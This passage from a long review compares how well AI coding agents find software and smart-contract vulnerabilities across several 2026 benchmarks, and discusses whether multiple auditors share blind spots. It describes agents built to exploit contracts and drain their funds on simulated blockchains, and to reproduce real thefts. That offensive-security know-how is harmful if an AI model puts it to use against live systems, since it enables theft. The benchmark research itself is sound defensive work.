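Incomplete lists of known flaws also affect the scores. *PROBE* (2026) found that frontier coding agents tend to find different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. At Airbnb, Sonnet 4.6 filed an average of five findings on each of nine snapshots that counted as misses, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri judged many of those findings to be real flaws. In those cases, measured recall understates how useful the auditor was, although the auditor still missed the known vulnerability.

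SecPRBench has a further bias. The projects merged all 265 changes before anyone reported the flaws, so the set leaves out vulnerabilities that a reviewer or a test caught earlier. If those were generally easier to spot, an auditor's recall would be higher on all submitted changes than on this benchmark. Flaws that got past existing checks are still the more useful test for a team that wants to know what an auditor would add to those checks.

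## How many vulnerabilities auditors find in a whole codebase

When an auditor reviews a code change, the diff shows it roughly where to look. An audit of a whole codebase has no diff to narrow the search. If the shop had merged its invoice page a year ago, those five lines would be unmarked among hundreds of thousands of others. The auditor would have to choose which files to read, notice that one function lacks an ownership check, and decide when it had searched enough.

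Recall varies more between studies when auditors review whole codebases than when they review single changes. The best systems found 82% of the known flaws in a set of Java projects and 81% of those in a set of blockchain programs, but only 11% of the flaws described in a set of recent security advisories. Most of this variation is probably due to differences in how the researchers built and scored the tests.

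An agent cannot read a large codebase all at once. In one of these tests, OpenAI's Codex could take in 272,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) at a time. At roughly ten tokens a line, a million lines of code is ten million tokens, about 37 times that limit. The agent therefore lists directories, searches for keywords and opens the files that seem most likely to contain vulnerabilities. When auditors reviewed single changes, they read the code containing close to 100% of the vulnerabilities, but in a large codebase that share can be much lower.

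### Known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares general coding agents with tools built to find vulnerabilities, using 265 known flaws. The 110 flaws in C and C++ projects are memory leaks, uses of memory after it has been freed, and null-pointer errors, in which a program follows a pointer that leads nowhere. The 155 Java flaws include injected commands and scripts, files that a program opens and never closes, and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder.

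The prompts specified which type of flaw to look for, and the agents had no internet access. A system got credit if it reported the vulnerable place in the code. The table combines the published counts for each type of flaw:

| System | Recall, C and C++ | Precision, C and C++ | Recall, Java | Precision, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 40.5% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 26.6% | 81.9% | 33.2% |
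| CodeQL | 13.6% | 1.3% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 1.8% | 2.6% | n/a | n/a |
| KNighter with GPT-5.4 | 0% | no findings | n/a | n/a |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | n/a | n/a | 31.4% (of 105) | 7.4% |

The two general agents together found about 60% of the C and C++ flaws, with a precision of 32%. The precision figure covers only findings that involve a file with a known flaw, so it leaves out false alarms elsewhere in the project.

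RepoAudit, KNighter and IRIS all use language models within a fixed procedure. RepoAudit starts from a short list of common functions that reserve memory and follows the data from there. KNighter turns past repairs into rules for a static analyser. The rules it built from 18 repairs matched none of the 110 flaws. Giving these tools a newer model improved their precision in several cases but hardly changed their recall. INFERROI, which looks only for unclosed files and similar leaks in Java, was the exception among the specialised tools. It found 66% of these leaks, compared with 78% for Codex and 90% for Claude Code.

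Recall also depended on the type of flaw. Codex found 68% of the memory leaks but only 40% of the use-after-free bugs, and Claude Code found 80% and 36%. The same agents would have had a higher average recall on a set with a larger share of leaks.

### Why the agents missed flaws

Codex missed 44 of the C and C++ flaws and Claude Code missed 45. Li and colleagues traced 40 of each agent's misses to search failures, in which the agent either did not recognise a function that mattered or recognised it but did not examine the place where the program misused it.

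A flaw in the Linux kernel illustrates the failure to recognise a function. The code calls nlmsg_new, a kernel-specific function, to reserve memory for a message. If a later step fails, the code returns early without releasing that memory. Both agents searched the file of more than 17,000 lines for functions that reserve memory, but neither picked out nlmsg_new. In the shop, the other failure might occur if an agent knew that Invoice.find returns private data but checked only three of the seven pages that call it.

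A few misses came from misreading the order in which code runs. In the image program ImageMagick, a function reserves memory, and one branch returns before releasing it. Claude Code found a release further down and classified the code as safe, although the early return skips that line.

The researchers then gave four systems a complete list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, and repeated the test on the 50 memory leaks:

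| System | Recall without the list | Recall with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
| RepoAudit | 0% | 48% |

A pipeline could have an agent compile such a list before the search, as GitHub's and Cloudflare's pipelines map a repository first. The gain would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because an agent's list would have gaps. The experiment also covers only leaks, which break the simple rule that a program must release whatever it reserves. A list of functions would help less with a missing ownership check, because the auditor would still need to know who is allowed to see which data.

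These causes differ from those on single changes, where the auditors mostly opened the right file but misdiagnosed the flaw. The difference comes partly from the scoring, since Li and colleagues gave credit for finding the right place. A wrong diagnosis of the right line could therefore still count as a detection, so the 60% probably overstates how many flaws a developer agent could repair from the reports.

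### Findings on current code

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on the latest versions of 24 open-source projects and modules. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in that code, so this part of the study can measure false alarms but not recall. The researchers labeled 35 of Codex's 44 findings and 28 of Claude Code's 131 as real vulnerabilities.

Codex also produced those labels, which is a reason for caution. People rechecked 621 labels across all the tools and agreed with 94% of them. The sample included up to ten findings per tool from each repository, so it probably covered most of Codex's own findings.

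The agents' average run took 15 minutes with Codex and 13 with Claude Code, while Cloudflare's full scans can take hours. The average cost was $5.38 with Codex and $9.67 with Claude Code. In its longest run, Codex processed six million input tokens, a figure that normally counts the same text again at each step. The largest project, the login system Keycloak, has six million lines. Codex can have read only a small part of it, so readers can infer little about the unread code from a short report on such a project.

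### Smart contracts and EVMbench

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. An attacker who finds a flaw in one can take the money immediately, and the owner usually cannot reverse the theft. In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, a test built on 120 serious vulnerabilities from 40 audits. Most of the vulnerabilities come from public competitions in which independent auditors look for flaws in a project's code.

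According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the test has three modes:

- Detect: the agent audits a repository, and a judge model checks its report against the known vulnerabilities.
- Patch: the agent edits the contracts. The original tests must still pass, and the attack must no longer work.
- Exploit: the agent attacks contracts on a private copy of a blockchain and has to drain their funds.

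*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that at the benchmark's launch, the best agent detected 45.6% of the vulnerabilities, and the best exploit score, on a selected subset, was 72.2%. OpenAI's announcement gives slightly different numbers, with 117 vulnerabilities and an exploit score of 71.0%. OpenAI attributes the stronger exploit results to the clear goal, since an agent can keep trying until it has drained the funds.

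An auditor has no such signal, and OpenAI found that agents sometimes stopped after identifying a single issue. The audits averaged three vulnerabilities each, so an agent that found one in every repository and then stopped would have a recall of 33%.

In patch mode, agents struggled to remove subtle flaws while keeping the contract's full functionality. But when the researchers told GPT-5.2 which mechanism was broken, it scored 90.2%. EVMbench concludes that most of the difficulty of patching lies in finding the vulnerability. The hint gave GPT-5.2 the kind of information a correct audit finding would contain, so the result suggests that a developer agent can repair most of these flaws if the auditor diagnoses them properly. However, the score is based on the benchmark's own tests, and smart contracts may be easier to repair than other software.

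### More configurations and fresh incidents

Peng and colleagues repeated the detection test in February and March 2026 with 26 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 found the most vulnerabilities, 57 of 120 (47.5%), which was close to the best score at launch. The next best configuration found 45.

They also ran three models in more than one harness. OpenCode, an open-source harness, beat the model maker's own harness in five of six comparisons, by up to 5 percentage points. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. GPT-5.3-Codex found 27.5% of the vulnerabilities on its low setting and 22.5% on its high one. The researchers tested most configurations only once, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

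All 26 configurations found a flaw in a project called Canto, but only Opus 4.6 found one in Coinbase's wallet, which lets several owners share an account that exists on many blockchains. The wallet stores its owners in a numbered list, and an instruction to remove owner number 2 on one blockchain also worked on the others, where number 2 could be somebody else. To find this flaw, an auditor has to consider what the same instruction would do to another blockchain's list.

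No configuration found either flaw in Sequence, another wallet. Opus 4.6 listed the mechanism that contained one of them as secure. A team that shortened its own review because of that statement would have been worse off than with no audit.

About 36 of the 40 repositories date from before August 2025, so their published audit reports may have been in the models' training data. To test on code with no such reports, Peng and colleagues collected 22 real thefts that happened after every model they used was released. Each theft involved one vulnerability. Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 20 that the researchers could grade (65%), and GPT-5.3-Codex found 13 of 22 (59%). Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools had placed second on the original test but came last on this one, with 30%.

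Recall on the unseen cases rose for seven of the eight configurations tested and fell only for Gemini, so memory cannot fully explain the earlier scores. It may still have contributed, because the thefts could be easier to detect than the earlier cases. Six of the thefts involved clear errors within a single function, and all or nearly all the agents found them. Every agent missed four others. With only 20 cases, a score of 65% is compatible with a true recall between about 43% and 82%.

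The exploit results were far worse. Five agents each tried to reproduce the 22 thefts on copies of the blockchain taken just before each attack, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit within six hours. The agents often misunderstood how a contract depended on others, or could not combine the loans, permissions and trades that the attack required. EVMbench's own exploit tasks run on a blank blockchain, which has none of this surrounding activity. *CyberChainBench* (2026) raises the same objection to EVMbench and runs its cases on copies of live blockchains.

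Failures like these could lead a validator that requires a working exploit to reject correct findings about complicated contracts. The validator would have an advantage, though, because the finding shows where the flaw is. On EVMbench, hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

Peng and colleagues conclude that agents cannot replace human judgement and work best as a first filter before human auditors. One of the three researchers works at BlockSec, a blockchain security company. Their detection scores also come from models that newer ones have since overtaken.

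### Newer models and written guidance

*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran EVMbench's detection test on models released in April and May 2026, each with and without 83 audit skills. These skills are folders of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them, and they typically contain checklists, rules for spotting flaws and report templates.

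| Model and harness | Recall without skills | Precision without skills | Recall with skills | Audits in which it opened a skill, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 65.8% | 28.8% | 80.8% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 51.7% | 20.1% | 53.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Antigravity | 39.2% | 27.6% | 41.7% | 13 |
| GLM-5.1, OpenCode | 30.0% | 12.1% | 34.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex | 28.3% | 11.7% | 26.7% | 0 |

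The best score without skills was therefore 20 points higher than at EVMbench's launch three months earlier. GPT-5.5 found 79 vulnerabilities without the skills and 97 with them, and its precision rose to 33.1%. Real but unlisted flaws count as errors in the precision figures.

The models that opened no skills show roughly how much results vary by chance. Opus 4.8 found two more vulnerabilities in its second run, DeepSeek in Codex found two fewer, and DeepSeek in Claude Code found three fewer. GPT-5.5's gain of 18 is well outside that range, so the guidance probably helped. Some of the gain may be specific to EVMbench, because 12 of the 83 skills include case studies or records of past incidents, which could overlap with the public audits the benchmark draws on.

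The choice of harness made little difference to DeepSeek, which found 26.7% to 28.3% of the vulnerabilities in each of three harnesses when it had no skills. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the harness, and that guidance does not help a weaker model that does not open it. The models that scored highest on single changes in SecPRBench are newer than any of the models tested here, so current models may well have higher recall on EVMbench.

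### Disputed labels

Some of the 120 vulnerabilities in EVMbench may not be real. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the benchmark's audits dated after August 2025 and judged four flaws rated as high severity to be invalid.

One label described an exchange where a customer could supposedly cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. OpenZeppelin points out that the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and that the contract refuses to cancel an order without one. Another label relied on a subtraction wrapping around to a huge value when a large number is taken from a smaller one, but the contract's version of the programming language stops the transaction instead. The other two described an attack during a withdrawal and the reuse of a signed payment on another network. OpenZeppelin argues that the contracts already block both.

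If OpenZeppelin is right, an auditor would lose points for correctly leaving out the four flaws. Removing those labels would change the totals only slightly. Opus 4.6's score would go from 57 of 120 to between 53 and 57 of 116, or 45.7% to 49.1%. It would still lead in the test by Peng and colleagues, but ten lower-ranked configurations are within four findings of one another and could change order. OpenZeppelin examined only part of the set, so more labels may be invalid. The company is also developing AI tools for this market.

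### EvoHunt and its learned playbooks

The lowest figures come from Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*. Their system, EvoHunt, has agents write their own audit instructions. It starts with an empty playbook and repeats these steps:

1. An auditor agent follows the current playbook on projects with known vulnerabilities.
2. An evaluator compares the findings with the published advisories.
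3. A reviser edits the playbook to address the failures.
4. The old and new versions compete on the next group of projects, and the better one survives.

The agents learned from 813 advisories published between 2023 and 2025. Wang and colleagues then froze the playbooks and tested them on 371 advisories from January to April 2026, all for high-severity or critical flaws. Each audit could last two hours. They also tested Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial scanner:

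| System | Target flaws found, out of 371 | Recall | Shown by a working exploit | Other serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, learned playbook | 42 | 11.3% | 31 | 370 |
| GLM-5.1, empty playbook | 36 | 9.7% | 18 | 211 |
| Codex Security | 34 | 9.2% | 13 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4, learned playbook | 23 | 6.2% | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4, empty playbook | 6 | 1.6% | 4 | 28 |

With its learned playbook, the open model GLM-5.1 found eight more target flaws than Codex Security and six more than it found with an empty playbook. Differences this small could be chance, but GPT-5.4's rise from 6 to 23 is much harder to explain by chance. Wang and colleagues produced each playbook only once, so another attempt might yield a better or worse one.

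A finding counted only if a judge model first rated it high-severity or critical on the evidence supplied, and it then identified the same faulty component and root cause as the advisory. Naming the right file or the right type of flaw was not enough, and a real vulnerability other than the target counted as a miss. One agent missed the target but found a flaw that let an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. The agent got no credit for this flaw, although a later advisory confirmed it.

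The last column of the table shows how many findings this rule leaves out. People inspected 29 of the 370 other findings made with GLM's playbook and judged 13 of the 29 false. If that sample is typical, about 200 of the 370 were real. A team would want those repaired too, so 11.3% understates the value of the audits. That figure is still a fair warning to a team worried about one particular flaw, because the auditor will usually miss that flaw and report something else.

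### A precise playbook and an exhaustive one

The two playbooks developed in opposite directions. GPT-5.4's is precise: it limits the agent to three to six parts of the program at a time, has it weigh competing explanations, and requires proof before it reports anything. All 23 of the agent's correct findings came with a working exploit. People inspected 25 of its 97 other findings and found no false ones.

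GLM's exhaustive playbook repeats instructions such as "CRITICAL: continue auditing ALL other vulnerability classes", because agents tend to stop or focus on one kind of flaw after an early success. It also requires three extra sweeps for flaws that agents often skip. Agents using it found 19 more of the targets than those using the precise playbook, but 11 of their 42 matches lacked a full exploit, and close to half of their other serious findings may have been false.

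The exhaustive playbook also helped weaker models more than the precise one did. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, found 2.4% of the targets with no playbook, 5.1% with the precise one and 6.5% with the exhaustive one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weaker model does better when told what to check than when it has to judge what to skip.

A developer agent that acts on every report needs the precise playbook, which produces few false findings. If a validator can filter the findings first, the exhaustive playbook is more useful because it finds more real flaws. Either playbook can also make the auditor miss something. In 2–7% of cases, the agent found the target with an empty playbook but missed it with a learned one.

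### Why the figures differ so much

Two of these studies tested Codex running GPT-5.4. It found 60% of the C and C++ flaws and 64% of the Java flaws in the test by Li and colleagues, but only 1.6% of the targets in EvoHunt's test, where it had an empty playbook. The tool and the model were the same, so the difference must come mainly from the tests and the instructions.

One likely reason is that Li and colleagues told the agents which type of flaw to look for, while EvoHunt's agents had to consider every type in each repository. Airbnb's repository audits also narrowed the search, by giving the auditor a list of modified files.

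The scoring rule also affects the results, as the gap on SecPRBench between finding the right file and finding the right cause showed. Li and colleagues gave credit for finding the right place in the code. EVMbench requires auditors to find the known vulnerability, and EvoHunt requires them to identify the known vulnerability's cause and give convincing evidence of serious harm.

Suppose an auditor searches 100 codebases, each with one target flaw. When it knows which type of flaw to look for, it reports the right place in 60. It explains the cause correctly in 45 of those, and in 30 it also makes a convincing case for serious harm. If it did not know the type, it might do all three in only 10. The same auditor's recall would then be 60% under the most lenient of these rules and 10% under the strictest.

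The tests also cover different types of vulnerability. Nearly two-fifths of the flaws in the test by Li and colleagues are leaks of memory or other resources, which agents find fairly easily. EvoHunt's advisories cover a much wider range, including flaws in permissions and in the handling of untrusted data. EVMbench covers only smart contracts, where many projects repeat the same well-known mistakes.

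The time limit probably explains less about how many vulnerabilities agents find than it seems to. Codex averaged only 15 minutes on the live projects that Li and colleagues chose, far below EvoHunt's two-hour limit. How an agent uses its time may matter more, since an agent that stops after its first finding gains nothing from a longer limit.

Training exposure could also widen the gap. GPT-5.4's training data runs to August 2025, before any of EvoHunt's test advisories, while the flaws used by Li and colleagues come from older public collections. Li and colleagues read the agents' session records and found no sign that the agents had drawn on published reports, but a model can benefit from what it saw in training without the records showing it. Recall on unseen flaws can still be high, as it was for the 22 blockchain thefts, at least when each case contains one flaw that somebody has already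 exploited.

### Which comparisons are valid

The most reliable comparisons change one thing and keep the test the same. The list of memory functions raised Codex's recall on leaks by 22 points, and the audit skills raised GPT-5.5's recall on EVMbench by 15 points. Both comparisons kept the model, code and scoring the same. EvoHunt's comparison of GPT-5.4 with and without a playbook is sound for the same reason. Its comparison of GLM-5.1 with Codex Security is weaker. It can show which product found more of these 371 flaws, but not why, because the model, harness and procedure all differ.

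EVMbench scores from different studies are roughly comparable because the studies use the same tasks and grading method. The rise from 47.5% for Opus 4.6 to 65.8% for GPT-5.5 is probably real progress, although newer models may also have seen more of the public audits. Rankings are less dependable, since Gemini fell from second place to last on the real thefts.

The gap between EvoHunt's 11.3% and the 78.1% that the best model scored on SecPRBench doesn't show how much harder it is to audit a whole codebase than a single change, because the flaws, the models and the rules for success all differ. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same auditor the same flaws twice, once in a change and once hidden in the full repository, and score both reports the same way.

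The shop's team could run a version of that test on its list of 20 old vulnerabilities. The team would give the auditor the old codebase and its usual time and budget, without naming files or types of flaw, and count a detection only when the report gives the right cause. With only 20 flaws, the detection rate would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, but it would measure the shop's own auditor on the shop's own code.

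## Whether several auditors find what one misses

If auditors miss vulnerabilities independently of one another, the share that all of them miss is the product of their miss rates. Two auditors with 80% recall would both miss only 4%, and a third equally good auditor would cut that to 0.8%. For n auditors with recalls R₁ to Rₙ:

share that all miss = (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

Monperrus's proposal that several agents should agree before a change goes through relies on this arithmetic.

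SecPRBench can be used to test the formula because all eight models reviewed the same 265 changes. Their miss rates ranged from 22% for Grok 4.6 to 68% for MiniMax M3, and the product of the eight rates is about 0.02%. If the models missed flaws independently, the expected number missed by all eight would be about 0.05 out of 265, or effectively none, but Yang and colleagues found that all eight missed 23.

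| Models combined | Flaws all would miss if independent | Flaws all missed | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 58 | 58 | 78.1% |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 | 3.5 | 27 | 89.8% |
| The same three and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9 | 24 | 90.9% |
| All eight | 0.05 | 23 | 91.3% |

More auditors help, since the top three together found 31 flaws that Grok 4.6 missed. But Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 sol missed the same flaws more often than chance would predict. If their misses had been independent, the two would have found about 251 flaws together, nine more than all eight models found.

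Adding models also quickly becomes expensive. Adding GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 to Grok 4.6 costs $5.59 more per review, and the developer agent receives about ten findings instead of three. If 1% of changes are vulnerable, each additional flaw found costs about $4,800, similar to the price of the extra flaws found by Defending Code. The four weakest models together cost $4.92 per review and found one flaw that the top four missed. At the same 1% rate, each additional flaw would cost about $130,000, more than the $50,000 loss in the earlier example.

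### Why auditors miss the same flaws

Misses coincide whenever some flaws are harder than others, even if the auditors never influence each other. Suppose the shop's codebase contains 100 vulnerabilities, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Each of two auditors has a 90% chance of finding an easy one and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
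| In the code | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Each auditor finds | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Both find | 48.6 | 0.4 | 49 |
| Both miss | 0.6 | 32.4 | 33 |

Each auditor has a recall of 58%, so the formula predicts that both would miss about 18 flaws (0.42 × 0.42). They miss 33, nearly all of them hard. The difference is the covariance of the two miss rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together from flaw to flaw:

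share that both miss = 0.42 × 0.42 + covariance = 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.33

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) traces this reasoning to Eckhardt and Lee, who used it to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

Difficulty probably accounts for some of the 23 flaws that all eight models missed. Thirteen of them are logic errors, and nine are in V8, the project with the lowest average recall. For nearly all of the 23, at least four models reported something but got the cause wrong or described another problem. Yang and colleagues list three other possible explanations. The judge's criteria may have been too hard to satisfy, the judge may have repeated the same error across reports, or the models may have learned the same habits from shared training data. The benchmark cannot distinguish among these explanations.

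Changing how a model searches can expose flaws that adding more models does not. Defending Code, running on Opus 5.5, completed 22 of the 23 cases and found six flaws that Opus 5.5 had missed in Claude Code. Going from the top three models to all eight had added only four flaws. The six reports contained 14 to 32 findings each, so a developer agent would have had a lot to read. Codex Security found none of the 23 flaws.

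### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers met the same problem decades earlier with N-version programming. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

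*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

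The versions were very reliable, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight versions failed at once. Versions from different universities also failed together, so bad habits learned at the same university can't explain all the joint failures.

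About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson considered three explanations: some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, or the specification may be flawed. They thought the last unlikely here, because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed problems in it. They concluded that calculations can overstate reliability if they assume versions fail independently, but not that having several versions is useless. Their evidence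 comes from one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by coding agents. These versions also failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures occurred where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

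Teams should not apply the voting rule to auditors, though. A program that disagrees with two others is probably wrong, but an auditor that reports a flaw the others missed may be the only one that analyzed the code correctly. A team that required a majority would discard many of the findings it added extra auditors to get.

### One finding in common out of 121

A comparison published in November 2026 seems to show that different models have different blind spots. The software security company Echo gave two Java libraries and one JavaScript package to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the models flagged 121 distinct potential issues between them. Only one appeared in all three reports, 20 in two, and 100 in one.

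On SecPRBench, by contrast, the top three models found 207, 202 and 198 flaws, for a combined total of 238 distinct flaws. All three must therefore have found at least 131 of the same flaws.

The two results count different things. Echo's 121 issues are claims, not checked against a list of the vulnerabilities in the code, so every speculative finding that only one model makes lowers the overlap. SecPRBench counts only confirmed flaws, including those that nobody found. Suppose two auditors review the shop's code, which has 20 known vulnerabilities. Both find the same 12 and miss the same eight, and each adds 30 claims that the other does not make. Their reports share only 12 of 72 claims (17%), even though the second auditor found none of the vulnerabilities that the first one missed.

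The tasks also differed. A SecPRBench auditor examines one change that is known to contain a flaw, while Echo's models searched whole packages. In such a broad search, each model may investigate different parts of the code. One of the packages has more than 350 million downloads a month, so earlier researchers may already have found most of the flaws that are easy to find.

Some of the differences between the models remained after validation. Echo ran automated proof-of-concept tests on 55 of the findings rated high or critical, and 42 passed. Claude Mythos found 25 of those, GLM-5.3 nine and GPT-5.6 Sol eight. But GPT-5.6 Sol found six of the seven that passed on one Java library, and on the other library GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other models missed. A team that used only Claude Mythos would have missed these.

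The 42 findings may include the same bug more than once, because Echo could credit a shared finding to each model. The projects' maintainers have not confirmed these findings. Echo did not test findings rated medium or low, and the models disagreed about severity. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw critical, Claude Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Echo's automated validation rated it low.

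Echo, which sells software security, ran each model once in its own search framework. Its researcher Yuval Saggie argues that a defender who relies on one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. This is a good reason to use more than one model, but the comparison does not show how much of the difference between models would also have appeared between two runs of the same model.

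### Running the same auditor again

Repeated runs of one auditor also differ, mostly in findings that nobody has confirmed. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk had several models each scan the same JavaScript code five times and compared their reports with the vulnerabilities found by its own scanner, Snyk Code. The models matched 158 of the scanner's findings at least once, and 134 of those (85%) in all five runs. Another 161 of the models' findings matched nothing in the scanner's list, and of these, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

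Four additional runs added at most 24 findings from Snyk Code's list. Unmatched findings rose from an average of 71 in one run to 161 in five. Some of these may be real flaws that the scanner missed. The count also exaggerates the disagreement, because the same flaw reported on a different line was counted as a new finding.

Confirmed findings also vary between runs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares the findings that reviewers validated from two runs of each of several models. Of the vulnerabilities that either run found, 35–83% appeared in both, and a single run found about 68–91%. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three runs. Gemini came close, but the researchers compare several of the others to a coin flip.

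Repeating an audit finds more, but each extra run tends to add fewer new findings. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten runs of a bug detector based on GPT-5 mini on identical input. Each run reported between 125 and 147 locations in the code. Together the runs reported 243, but only 56 of those appeared every time. One run covered a little over half of the total on average, three covered 76%, and five covered 86%. Of the findings that rested on several separate judgements within a run, 73% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of those that rested on one judgement.

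The researchers warn that reproducibility is not the same as recall. Ten runs may find nearly everything this detector can report and still miss many vulnerabilities. A team that keeps every finding from every run also keeps the occasional false alarms. An auditor with a 5% chance of flagging a particular safe function would have a 40% chance of flagging it at least once in ten independent runs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) counts a flaw as found if any of several readings flags it, and reports the false-positive rate alongside recall when it compares models from one vendor.

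Yang and colleagues ran each model on SecPRBench only once, so running Grok 4.6 again might have turned up some of the 31 flaws that GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 added.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A team with two audits of the same code can try to use the overlap between the reports to estimate how many vulnerabilities both audits missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they might catch and mark 100 fish in a lake, release them, and later catch 80, of which 20 have marks. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish should be about a quarter of the population, and the lake should have about 400 fish.

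For auditors, each report is a catch, and the flaws in both reports are the marked fish:

estimated total = flaws A found × flaws B found / flaws both found

GPT-6 sol found 202 of SecPRBench's flaws, GPT-5.6 sol found 148, and both found 144:

202 × 148 / 144 ≈ 208

The two models found 206 of the benchmark's 265 flaws between them, so 59 remain, but the estimate suggests that only about two do.

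The method assumes that GPT-6 sol is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not GPT-5.6 sol has found it. But GPT-6 sol found 97% of the flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found and only 50% of those that it missed (58 of 117). The overlap therefore consists mainly of easier flaws, and estimating GPT-6 sol's recall from it gives 97% when the real recall is 76%. For the same reason, the method underestimates the shop's total of 60 easy and 40 hard flaws, giving 58 × 58 / 49, or 69, instead of 100.

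Pairs that use the same model in two harnesses give similar underestimates:

| Pair of auditors | Found by either | Estimated total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol, both in Codex | 206 | 208 | 265 |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and in Defending Code | 223 | 225 | 260 |
| GPT-5.6 sol in Codex and in Codex Security | 157 | 159 | 265 |

In each case, the method implies that the two auditors have found almost everything. The third pair had in fact missed 108 flaws.

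Unconfirmed findings instead make the estimate too high. The two auditors that agreed on 12 of the shop's vulnerabilities and added 30 separate claims each would produce an estimate of 42 × 42 / 12, or 147, for a list of 20. A team has to validate the findings and remove duplicates before using the formula, and should still treat the result as a minimum if the auditors are likely to share blind spots.

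With a list of known vulnerabilities, we can check this more directly by counting how many of the first auditor's misses the second auditor finds. GPT-5.6 sol found 56% of all the SecPRBench flaws, but only four of the 63 that GPT-6 sol missed (6%). Defending Code found 31 of the 68 flaws that Opus 5.5 missed in Claude Code (46%), so it was far more useful as a second auditor than GPT-5.6 sol.

### When one model writes and audits the code

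Ghanem argues that running the developer and auditor agents on one model removes much of the independence that their separate roles were meant to provide. A model that tends to write a flawed pattern presumably does so because the pattern looks normal to it, and it may then accept the same pattern in review. He proposes measuring the effect with this ratio:

ρ = auditor's miss rate on the developer agent's flaws / its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere

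A ratio of 1 means that the two agents fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they share blind spots. Suppose the shop's auditor misses 20% of the flaws in a public benchmark but 50% of those that its own developer agent writes. The ratio is 50/20, or 2.5, and a shop that relied on the benchmark would expect the auditor to catch 80% of the developer agent's flaws when it catches 50%. Ghanem treats it as a hypothesis that agents building, defending and attacking software fail together when they run on the same model, and says that nobody has yet measured this.

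In *Broken by Default*, models missed 21.3% of the proven flaws in their own code. The paper does not report their miss rate on code from elsewhere, so it cannot show whether they were more likely to miss flaws in their own code.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* has a better comparison, though it tested whether programs worked and not whether they were secure. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and wrote a final version:

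| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 |
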